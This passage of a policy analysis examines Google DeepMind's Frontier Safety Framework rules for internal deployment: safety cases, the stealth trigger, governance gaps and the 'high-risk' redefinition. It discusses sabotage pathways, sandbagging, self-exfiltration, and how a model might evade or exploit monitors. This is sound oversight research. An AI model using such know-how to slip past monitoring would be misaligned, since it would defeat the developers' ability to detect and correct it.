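These checks could catch a model before wide internal use. Google arguably has to make them, because it cannot comply with the rule unless it knows whether a model has reached a CCL. But Google DeepMind conducts its risk management "as appropriate", which leaves the timing to its own judgement. It was more specific about early testing in version 2.0, which said it planned to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities "before and during training" where appropriate.

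Checking each new version would also miss changes to an existing model's setup. Engineers might connect the model to better tools, give it more computing power or let it run experiments on its own. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from such combinations, so a model could reach acceleration level 1 without any new training.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier than our CCLs" and intended for models that might reach a CCL before the next assessment. The warning time gets shorter as research speeds up. If a threshold gives six months' warning at the old pace, it gives about three months' warning at twice that pace. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if its safety buffer becomes too small.

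### The lower trigger added in 2026

Version 3.1 also has a trigger that does not depend on research ability. A model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL when it can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Version 3.0 defined its first instrumental reasoning level in almost the same way, but Google DeepMind has now attached a procedure to the definition.

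For a model at this level, staff periodically assess the residual risk from misalignment. They may consider how the model tends to behave, what it can do and how well Google's defences would work against it. The assessments must consider high-risk internal deployments. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google commits to adding safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

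No safety case is necessary at this level, but the general procedure for ML R&D and misalignment, which covers TCLs as well as CCLs, allows a high-risk internal deployment only after the governance function has found the residual risk acceptable. The passage on the TCL mentions only periodic assessments, which could start after deployment. The two passages are consistent if the first assessment comes before deployment and the others follow at intervals, but Google DeepMind does not specify that sequence or the length of the intervals.

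The standard is also easier to meet than the one for a CCL. Google can show that its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or conclude that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for such harm. The second route relies heavily on judging the model's propensities, which a model at this level may be able to hide.

The TCL nevertheless covers some models that acceleration level 1 misses. A model can reach the TCL before anyone uses it, and a stealthy model counts even if it is poor at AI research. A model also reaches the TCL if Google cannot tell whether it could undermine human control, whereas uncertainty about whether a model has accelerated AI progress gives Google no clear basis for finding that it is at acceleration level 1.

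## What the safety case must show and who approves it

A model that reaches an ML R&D CCL needs a safety case. Google DeepMind calls this an "assessable" argument, meaning one that a reader can check step by step. Good test results meet that description only if someone explains why they make the deployment safe.

### Where the method comes from

Safety cases come from industries in which a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies now also write them for offshore installations, cars, healthcare systems and high-rise buildings. Regulators who rely on safety cases set a goal and leave the company to show how it meets it, instead of prescribing each technical measure. This suits a new technology because nobody yet knows the right measures.

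A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose a company claims that its monitoring software would catch an AI agent that tampered with training code. The evidence might be a test in which staff planted 200 harmful changes and the monitor flagged 196. In the argument, the company would explain why the planted changes resemble those a misaligned model would make. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. One defeater would be that the staff planted only crude changes. The company would then have to either run a better test or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

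In 2024, researchers began adapting the method to frontier AI in earnest, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on it.

### The three steps

Google DeepMind sets out the process for the ML R&D levels in section 3.1.2 of version 3.0.

**Building the safeguards and the argument.** Staff develop the two together and revise both as they find weaknesses. The safeguards may combine the ML R&D deployment mitigations, such as monitoring and alignment training, with measures against large-scale misuse. Staff test them with automated evaluations and red teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards, and they study how harm could come about. The safety case then takes into account factors such as:

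- **The effect of the safeguards.** Tests may indicate that neither outsiders nor the model itself is likely to get around them.
- **What could still go wrong.** This covers misuse, misalignment, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the chance that someone or something disables the safeguards.
- **The scope of the deployment.** A small, private deployment may carry much less risk than a large or public one.
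- **The record so far.** Staff consider the model's tendencies and the frequency and severity of related incidents. A bad record calls for stronger safeguards.

The corresponding list for misuse has a fifth factor, whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. Google DeepMind left it out here, which makes sense for internal use because a rival's release does not make a model with access to Google's training code safer. The words "such as" still allow Google to raise other considerations.

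**Review before deployment.** The governance function then approves or rejects the safety case.

Google may later revise the safety case and the safeguards if "post-market monitoring" shows a need, and staff must submit material changes to the governance function. That term refers to monitoring products with customers, so for a model that only employees use, Google would presumably rely on its own logs and incident reports. Google DeepMind sets no expiry date for approvals and does not require employees to stop using the model while the governance function considers a material change.

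In version 3.1, Google DeepMind made the safety case a supplement to a residual risk assessment, which judges the risk that remains after the safeguards. Staff now write this assessment and add a safety case if the model has reached a CCL. The four factors have moved to the assessment, which "could" take them into account. The practical difference may be small, since the governance function still has to consider the safety case before it accepts the risk.

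### A sketch of a case for internal use

The framework contains no template, so this example is invented. In it, Google wants 3,000 researchers and engineers to use a model at acceleration level 1 as an agent that edits training code and runs experiments. The main claim might be that using the model this way for the next six months, with a stated set of tools and safeguards, will not raise the likelihood of severe harm above an acceptable level. Four sub-claims could support this claim.

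| Sub-claim | Evidence it would need | A doubt the authors would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have found the main ways in which this use could lead to severe harm | A list of pathways, such as falsified safety research or weakened security code, and a separate list by people who had not seen the first | Both groups may have missed the same pathway |
| The model is very unlikely to attempt any of them | Alignment tests, audits for hidden goals, and the record of smaller trials | The model may behave well because it recognises a test |
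| If it tried, the safeguards would stop it before it did serious damage | Exercises in which a model attempts sabotage against the monitoring in actual use, plus measured response times | Real sabotage may be subtler than the exercises |
| These three claims will remain true while the approval lasts | Checks on new tools and capabilities, and a list of events that end the approval | Engineers may extend the model's access without telling the authors |

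Anthropic divides its real assessments in a similar way. The sabotage section of its *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, starting with what one would expect from training incentives and experience with earlier models, followed by the results of alignment tests.

The second and third sub-claims work together. For a single pathway,

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail | attempt).

If the model has a 1% chance of attempting sabotage during the six months, and the safeguards miss 5% of attempts, the risk is 0.05%. This calculation holds only if the 5% applies to the attempts this model would make. A capable model could wait until the monitor is weak, or it might have helped to write the monitor. The safeguards could then miss far more attempts than the exercises suggested, so a reviewer should be wary of any safety case that multiplies two small probabilities as if they were independent.

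When the concern is misuse by customers, a safety case for public release can rely partly on the model itself, because developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's section on misuse therefore mentions refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) as evidence. In internal deployment, Google knows the users and broadly trusts them, but the model itself may be the source of harm. Refusals are weak evidence against this risk, since a model that covertly pursues its own goals can cause harm without receiving a dangerous request. The safeguards therefore have to work without the model's cooperation.

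An internal model may have the wider access that Stix and colleagues warned about, but Google controls the whole environment, so it can record what the model does and withdraw access quickly. The two kinds of case overlap when Google publicly releases a model that has reached an ML R&D CCL, because the company must then consider both misuse and misalignment.

### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

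Where it defines a safety case, Google DeepMind refers readers to a May 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues at the company, who argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming when deployed internally. The paper is the closest thing to an official example of a safety case, although it concerns misalignment and predates the September 2025 rule.

The argument has two premises:

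1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers tested whether they are. The reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the logic, modelled the system, mapped routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case fails.

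They challenged the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without any stealth.

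CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as a threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show how much damage a privileged change can do but reveal less about whether a saboteur could make one repeatedly without detection. They are still enough to put the premise in doubt, because Phuong and colleagues supported it mainly by analogy to employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging companies.

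For the second premise, the reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the relevant abilities on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence about its abilities in actual use. Phuong and colleagues had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers also divided the system Google would deploy into eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls and human supervisors, and the tests covered only one, the core language model. A model with memory and web access may learn much more about its situation than it shows in a short test.

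The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" in the safety case meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Google DeepMind later defined it as release to Google employees, which suggests the wider meaning. Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, but they gave no measurable sign that it no longer held. The reviewers thought this serious because stealth and situational awareness depend on abilities that developers are trying to improve, such as planning and working independently.

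The other two counter-cases concern people and organisations. Human supervisors get tired of alerts and come to trust automated work, and an AI system can produce more than they can read. In aviation and nuclear power, tests of the finished product are never enough without evidence that the organisation builds and operates it safely.

The reviewers judged the paper as if Google had used it to approve a deployment, though they could not establish whether it had. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' own bias. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may hold documents they never saw. They praised the paper's clear structure and the release of its tests, and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. Their findings give no reason to think that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but they suggest that a governance function should reject a case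 of this quality if the model had access to critical systems.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's closest equivalent, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), relied less on any single argument. The October 28, 2025 report assessed the risk that the company's deployed models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would take misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It covered both internal and external use and rated the risk very low but not completely negligible.

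Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described how the team arrived at this. The work took about six months and produced a report of roughly 60 pages. The team had first planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None of them was strong enough alone:

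- **Capability.** Without monitoring, current models "can just do a lot of quite scary things".
- **Alignment.** Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign goals, but could not rule out a rare failure in which something in the context throws a model off its normal behaviour.
- **Control.** Neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the monitoring infrastructure that a convincing argument would need.

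The team instead identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, each defined by the critical action a model would have to take. Examples include tampering with safety experiments, stealing its own weights and sabotaging government decisions. They made a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's defences, then wrote a few pages on each pathway, arguing from those claims that the risk was low.

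Most of the later work was asking people who would in practice see the model do something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. The team had to consult hundreds of people, and in the process found weaknesses in the company's defences, such as a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the pathways. Finding such weaknesses is a good reason to write safety cases, even if one distrusts their conclusions.

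An internal team and METR each reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, with access to the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Both agreed with the overall assessment of risk but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of the outside check that Google's rule does not require.

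Bowman and colleagues avoided calling their report a "safety case" because it described the existing level of risk rather than arguing that they had met a level set in advance. Bowman added that in other fields the term implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and the report more than five months later. That timing would be a problem for Google, because the September 2025 rule requires the safety case to come first. Bowman expected later reports to be faster, since they could reuse much of the work. But an assessment made after release has evidence that an earlier one lacks. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public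 use for weeks without a major incident. A governance function that decides before deployment can get such evidence only from a limited trial.

### Whether the method transfers to AI

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method's substance. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in other industries, but that justification works only if they also adopt the techniques that made the method successful there.

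Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers tend to train a model, test it for dangerous behaviour and only then argue that it is safe to deploy. They warn that this can lead to "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of design and maintain it until they retire the system. Decisions throughout development make an aircraft engine safe, and tests such as those for bird strikes are only one part of the argument.

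Google DeepMind's process avoids part of this criticism because staff develop the safeguards and the safety case together and may update both after deployment. But the deployment review does not apply to further development, so the governance function does not have to judge a safety case until the model exists and employees are waiting to use it. By then it is hard to act on a finding that the company should have trained the model differently.

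Another complaint is that some published AI safety cases attach test results to a claim without an argument connecting the two. In one example, a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack rests on test results alone, so a reader cannot tell why those results should establish it.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that many quantitative techniques from engineering may not work for AI systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict. AI developers can therefore adopt the discipline of the older method, but they lack the failure rates that make it much more convincing in other industries. Bowman's reluctance to use the term "safety case" reflects the same difficulty. A Google safety case could still help organise evidence and expose gaps, but its approval would carry less weight than that of a nuclear plant's safety case.

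### The unnamed governance function

Approving a safety case depends heavily on judgement, so it matters who decides. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a committee, a department or a senior executive. The word "appropriate" suggests that different deployments might go to different bodies. The framework does not require the people who approve a safety case to be independent of those who built the model or want to use it. This is a concern for internal deployments because the company's own researchers use the model, and a delay slows their work.

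The governance section of Version 3.1 is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with clearly allocated responsibilities. The structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. Google DeepMind does not name any body or office there.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post written in a personal capacity on the GovAI team's Frontier Risk blog, welcomes the update overall but calls this section "thin". The section leaves out who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. The last two omissions matter most for the September 2025 rule, because a review protects people only if someone can refuse approval and not be overruled. The public text does not establish that the safety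 reviewers have that power.

Google may well have detailed internal procedures that it keeps private, as large companies often do. A short public section is no evidence that its procedures are weak, but outsiders have to trust that they are sound without being able to check.

### The acceptance standard

The governance function should judge the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that "the increase in likelihood of severe harm has been reduced to an acceptable level". Google DeepMind does not quantify that level or define severe harm precisely. Shah and colleagues had earlier left the exact threshold open because they thought society should decide it. The external reviewers of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case objected that, until society agrees on a threshold, the company must state what scale of harm its argument covers.

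The standard also concerns an increase, which requires a baseline. The natural baseline is not deploying the model, and version 3.1 supports this by referring to the increase "from the proposed deployment". But judging each deployment separately can miss the combined risk. If Google approved ten deployments in a year, and each independently added a 0.1% chance of severe harm, the combined chance would be about 1%. A governance function might accept each deployment but not the total, on which the framework sets no limit.

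In April 2026, Google DeepMind removed the words "for example" from its criteria for accepting risk. Those words had left room to accept a model on other grounds, and without them the criteria read as conditions. The criteria remain flexible because Google assesses the safeguards using "considerations such as" their effectiveness and the model's tendencies.

Google DeepMind defends this flexibility on the grounds that the science is immature. It writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it relies on expert estimates for quantities that tests cannot measure. A central principle for the company is that safeguards should match the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". A fixed rule could require too many safeguards for a harmless deployment and too few for a dangerous one.

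The external review offers some support for this. The reviewers tried to weigh Google DeepMind's evidence with likelihood ratios, which compare how likely a result is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. They chose not to publish point estimates because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. If six specialists could not produce credible numbers for one model in three months, a numerical limit in the framework might only give a false impression of precision.

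The immaturity of the science explains only why there is no number. Google could still name the body that decides, require it to be independent, and record the reasons for its decisions. Expert judgement is easier to trust when people know who the experts are and what they had to gain. Proportionality also means weighing the benefits of innovation in a safety decision, and with internal use those benefits go first to the company making the decision.

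### No required outside reviewer

Google DeepMind may involve outsiders "where appropriate", but it does not require anyone outside the company to read a safety case before approval, and it does not promise to publish the case or announce a decision. It aims to inform governments when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. But approving a safety case would normally mean that Google considered the risk mitigated, so governments probably wouldn't learn of a mistaken approval this way.

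One round of outside review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case took four person-months, which a company that replaces its models every few months might find too slow. A useful reviewer of internal deployment would also need to know about the company's security and unpublished research. The external reviewers suggested that developers publish what they can and give trusted reviewers controlled access to the rest. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that this is feasible, though Bowman reported that it took several attempts to work out which information to share and how.

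METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends periodic third-party assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. These could check whether earlier approvals had been sound without delaying each deployment, but they would come too late to stop the first bad deployment. METR also cautions that its own pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, so involving an outside reviewer does not guarantee a demanding check.

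### The 2026 transfer of the responsibility team

In August 2026, Google began to reorganise its AI work. Nolan reported in *Fortune* that the restructuring followed delays to models and several prominent departures (*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September, which would bring the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). Some people inside Google worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

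In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) described the team's members as specialists who assess the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They may therefore produce some of the evidence that safety cases depend on.

Neither report connects the team to the approval of safety cases. The transfer could have moved the governance function, changed who supplies it with evidence, or left the review of internal deployments unchanged. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because Google DeepMind has never named the governance function.

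## What counts as large-scale, and the 2026 change to high-risk

Under the September 2025 rule, the governance function has to review an internal deployment only if it is large-scale. Google DeepMind used "large scale internal deployment" or a close variant five times in version 3.0 of the framework, but didn't define it or give a number or example.

The only guidance on what counts as large-scale is a remark, in the list of factors for a safety case, that a small and private deployment "may pose substantially less risk" than a big or public one. Google DeepMind wrote this for staff who are already preparing a safety case, so it does not help them decide whether they need one. The same remark appears in the section on misuse, which covers only external releases, where a private trial clearly differs from a public launch. Internal deployments are all private, so only the distinction in size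 applies to them, and Google DeepMind does not specify where small ends and large begins.

### What scale could measure

The simplest measure is the number of employees who can use the model, and it also fits Google DeepMind's own usage best. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes low-risk external deployments as "small scale and private releases", such as a release to "a small number of trusted testers", so small scale there seems to mean few people. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish access for a whole company, for selected teams, and for a handful of people such as its leaders. But whether a headcount is large depends on the organization it is compared with. Three thousand users could be a large part of a research laboratory but would be under 2% of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

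Google could instead count running copies of the model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. A headcount would miss most of this activity, but a count of copies can exaggerate it. Anthropic has also reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so 10,000 open sessions would contain only about 2,000 working agents.

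Computing power largely avoids this problem, since an idle session uses little of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* discusses a limit on the total computing power that a model uses while running. Regulators could verify such a limit, and companies would find it harder to game than a description of what the model does. It would also restrict how long a model could run, and be exposed to theft, before the company had to meet its obligations. But computing power may not track risk, since a model that summarises millions of documents could use far more of it than one that rewrites a security program.

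Another possibility is the length of time a model works without supervision, but that depends on what counts as supervision. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those. People therefore review roughly one transcript in every one to two million. Nearly all of this work is unsupervised if only human review counts as supervision, but hardly any is if automated monitoring also counts.

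Finally, scale could refer to the breadth of a model's permissions. Stix and colleagues distinguish between permission to read, write and execute. An agent with read access might see the company's code and how its oversight systems work. Write access lets the agent draft new training code, and execute access lets it add that code to the company's codebase without waiting for an engineer. People do not usually call this scale, but it greatly affects how much damage one copy of a model could do.

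Companies can already measure most of these things. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people can still oversee it. They consider researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power relatively easy to track, and list AI permissions among the most feasible places to start tracking oversight. They recommend using several metrics together because none is reliable alone.

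### Five test cases

Which deployments count as large-scale depends on the measure used. These five cases are invented, and each model has already reached an ML R&D CCL.

- **A small team with many agents.** Thirty researchers direct 3,000 agents that run AI experiments around the clock on an isolated computing cluster. A person checks each agent's work every 12 hours.
- **A chat assistant.** Some 50,000 employees each use the model for ten minutes a day. It answers questions but cannot act on any company system.
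- **A single agent with write access.** One agent edits the code that will train the next model. An engineer looks at its work every two hours.
- **A growing pilot.** Forty employees try the model for two weeks, each working with one copy for eight hours a day. Their managers then extend the pilot every two weeks and add a quarter more people each time.
- **An automated pipeline.** A program sends documents to 200 copies of the model, which decide around the clock which ones to include in the next model's training data. No employee uses the model directly or reads its decisions.

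The table applies one cut-off for each measure. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and hours of running time stand in for computing power.

| Case | Over 1,000 staff | Over 1,000 copies at once | Over 10,000 hours of running time a day | Over 8 hours between human checks | Can change how Google trains, tests or secures models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team, 3,000 agents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
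| Chat assistant | Yes | Yes, narrowly | No | No | No |
| Single agent | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Growing pilot | After 30 weeks | After 30 weeks | After 32 weeks | No | No |
| Automated pipeline | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The chat assistant runs for about 8,300 hours a day in total (50,000 × 10 minutes), an average of about 1,040 conversations at once over an eight-hour working day. The 3,000 agents run for 72,000 hours a day, nearly nine times as long, though only 30 people use them.

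Headcount, the measure closest to Google DeepMind's own usage, gives the worst result. It includes the chat assistant, which is probably the least dangerous of the five, and leaves out the small team, the single agent and the pipeline. Counting copies includes the small team but still leaves out the single agent and the pipeline. Raising the cut-off to 2,000 copies would exclude the chat assistant and keep the small team, so the result also depends on the cut-off, which Google DeepMind never set.

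The last two measures work better together, because they include the small team, the single agent and the pipeline, and leave out the chat assistant. But they describe how a model works and what it can access, and neither is a natural meaning of "large scale". A Google employee who read the September 2025 rule in good faith could easily conclude that one agent editing training code needed no review.

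### Reasons to leave the term open

Any numerical threshold would have become outdated quickly. The share of new code at Google that AI generates rose from more than a quarter in 2024 to half by early 2026, according to an Alphabet figure that Chan and colleagues cite. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work led by AI agents rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, Pistillo and colleagues report. A threshold of 1,000 agents might have seemed high in September 2025 and covered much ordinary work a year later. But Google DeepMind committed in version 3.0 to updating the framework at least once a year, so it could have revised the number.

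Google also could not know what form later deployments would take. Stix and colleagues describe three levels of delegation: light professional help, support with part of a person's work, and a virtual worker that makes its own decisions and might replace whole teams. Counting users suits the first level but helps little with the third. Some systems are hard to count at all, because one model calls on others and decides which to use.

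A fixed number would also be easy to avoid. With a limit of 1,000 users, two departments could each run a trial with 900. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that one internal system can split into several variants adapted to different purposes, and a company could count these separately. An open term lets a conscientious reviewer treat them as one deployment.

Requiring a full safety case for every widely used model could also weaken review. The governance function might spend much of its time on assistants that write meeting notes, and reviewers who see mostly harmless deployments may pay less attention to a dangerous one.

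### Problems with an open term

The main objection is that Google decides case by case whether its own rule applies. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind made the governance function responsible for judging the safety case but did not assign anyone to decide beforehand whether a deployment was large enough to need one. That decision could fall to the team that wants to use the model. A team under pressure to deliver has a reason to describe its deployment as small, and if nobody challenges that description, the governance function may never hear of the deployment.

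Outsiders cannot check the decision either, because internal use gets much less scrutiny than a public release. Even for a released model, public documents can leave basic questions open. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that its reviewers could not establish whether Google used the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case in a deployment decision. A model that never leaves the company may have no public documents at all.

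Version 3.0 does not define "large-scale", so even if Google published how many employees were using a model, critics could not show that it had broken the rule. If they argued that 5,000 users was a large deployment, the company could reply that it was small for Google.

The growing pilot illustrates a further problem. It starts with 40 people and grows by 25% every two weeks, so after *n* extensions it has

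40 × 1.25^n

users. That is about 1,140 people after 15 extensions, or 30 weeks, and over 10,000 after 25 extensions, or 50 weeks. The largest single step is still only a 25% increase. A manager who approves one more extension is not obviously launching a large-scale deployment, since the pilot will be only a little larger than the one that colleagues approved two weeks earlier.

Because "large-scale" has no fixed limit, Google can go from a small pilot to company-wide use without anyone identifying which of these extensions should have required a review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the same difficulty in laws that require an assessment before deployment, including California's SB 53, which refers to "extensive" internal use without defining it. A model may move from experiments to everyday work as its uses, permissions and connections to other systems steadily expand,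 with "no single triggering moment".

These objections are stronger than the arguments for flexibility, because Google DeepMind could have given some guidance without setting one rigid number. It could have listed a few deployments that always count as large-scale, such as any with more than 1,000 users or any that can change training code, and left other cases to judgement. It could also have assigned the decision to someone outside the team that wants the model. If the figures were commercially sensitive, it could have shared them only with auditors or government officials, as Chan and colleagues suggest for some of their metrics.

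### The switch to "high-risk"

Nearly seven months after introducing the rule, Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" in version 3.1. It made this change in the criteria for accepting risk, in the introduction to its ML R&D mitigations, and twice in the section on deployment mitigations. In a fifth passage, the company had expressed confidence that it could judge the risk before a model was "released or deployed internally at scale". It shortened this to before a model "is deployed".

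The new glossary defines high-risk internal deployments as releases limited to the company's employees, for uses "with the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". It gives two examples, "building internal security infrastructure or automating ML R&D". The definition does not mention the number of users or copies, or the amount of computing power.

Size no longer determines whether an internal deployment needs review, but staff may still consider it as one factor in a residual risk assessment, where Google DeepMind repeats its remark about small and private deployments. Size can therefore affect how strong a deployment's safeguards need to be. For external releases, Google DeepMind still defines the low-risk category by small scale and privacy.

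### A change without an announcement

Google DeepMind did not mention the switch in either of the obvious places. The list of changes at the end of version 3.1 has six entries:

- new tracked capability levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk
- the merger of the misalignment and ML R&D domains
- stronger recommended security for the misuse CCLs
- more detail on risk management
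- a description of internal governance
- a glossary

The last entry covers the document that contains the new definition but doesn't mention that the definition replaces an older trigger. Flynn and colleagues' announcement of version 3.0 now has a short note on version 3.1. The note mentions only the tracked capability levels and the additional detail on risk management.

Two published reviews of the update do not mention the switch either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists the main changes, says the glossary defines key terms, and notes that version 3.1 is the only update that came without a press release. Rijo covers all six entries in the list of changes and calls the last three, including the glossary, editorial. That describes the list fairly, but the glossary contains one of the document's most important changes for internal deployments.

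The reason for the switch can therefore only be inferred. It may have come from the misalignment section of version 3.0, where Google DeepMind had already used the term "high-stakes internal deployments". When Google DeepMind merged that section with the one on ML R&D, it had two terms for internal deployments that needed extra care, and it may have preferred the one based on risk.

Google DeepMind may also have seen the new wording as a clarification. Its reasons for the original rule included the incentive for "greater (and therefore higher risk) deployment", which treats size as a sign of risk. If "large-scale" was only a rough way of saying "risky", then "high-risk" states the purpose more directly, although the two terms do not cover the same deployments.

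Outside researchers had recommended something similar. In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* discussed rules that depend on what a system does, including whether the company relies on it for important work, whether it can access sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Apollo Research had already recommended considering a system's setting, tools and permissions. Google DeepMind cites neither work as a reason for the change.

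### The same five cases under version 3.1

The new definition gives clearer answers for most of the five cases.

| Case | "Large scale" in version 3.0 | "High-risk" in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small team, 3,000 agents | Unclear: few people but many copies | Yes, because the agents automate ML R&D |
| Chat assistant | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Single agent with write access | Probably no | Probably yes |
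| Growing pilot | At some point, with no clear date | Depends on the use; growth alone does not matter |
| Automated pipeline | Unclear: no users and a modest number of copies | The use qualifies, but the reference to employees causes doubt |

The small team is now an easy case for review. It uses agents to run AI experiments, which is close to Google DeepMind's own example, and having few researchers is no longer a reason against a review.

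The single agent probably qualifies too. Editing training code is part of AI research and development, and an agent with that access could insert a flaw that affects the next model. The definition requires only the "potential" to enable a severe threat scenario, and the two examples are not the only cases it covers, so an agent can qualify even if it only helps with the work and doesn't automate it.

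Whether the growing pilot is high-risk depends on what the 40 employees use the model for. If they use it to design and run AI experiments, Google needs to review the deployment before the first of them starts, so growth in small steps is no longer a problem. If they use it to summarise research papers, the pilot can grow to 10,000 people without becoming high-risk.

But the work itself can change gradually. Employees may start by asking the model for summaries, then for experiment plans, then for code, and eventually let it run the code. The new definition removes the problem of a growing number of users but leaves a similar problem with expanding uses, which may be harder to notice because no headcount records them. Google DeepMind does not describe a check for whether an ordinary internal deployment has become a high-risk one.

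### Gains from the new definition

The change makes the rule better fit the danger it is meant to address, because a model that builds security systems or automates AI research can do serious damage even without thousands of users.

The change also gives outsiders a criterion they can compare with Google's public statements. To challenge a decision under version 3.0, they would have needed unpublished figures and an agreed threshold. Under version 3.1, they can ask whether employees use a model to automate AI research, and Google sometimes answers such questions voluntarily. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind concluded that "some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". This suggests that some internal uses already resemble the glossary's example, although a review is mandatory only when the model has also reached one of the framework's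 capability levels.

A definition based on use is harder to verify. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* presents this as the main trade-off: criteria based on what a system does match the risk better but rely on the company's own account, while numerical limits are easier to check but may include or exclude the wrong systems. Google DeepMind's original term had neither advantage because it referred to size without setting a limit, whereas the new term at least matches the risk.

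### Wide but routine use

Some deployments that plausibly needed review under version 3.0 no longer do. The chat assistant with 50,000 users is the clearest example.

This is probably the right result for a simple assistant, because it cannot act by itself and a person decides what to do with each answer. Google can also apply monitoring and other safeguards without a formal review.

Still, rare failures become common in a very large deployment. If each of the 50,000 employees had five conversations with the assistant on each of 250 working days, there would be 62.5 million conversations a year. A model that gave deliberately misleading advice in one conversation in a million would do so about 60 times a year. Most of these incidents would be minor, but some employees may work on security or model training, and they might trust an assistant that has been reliable for months.

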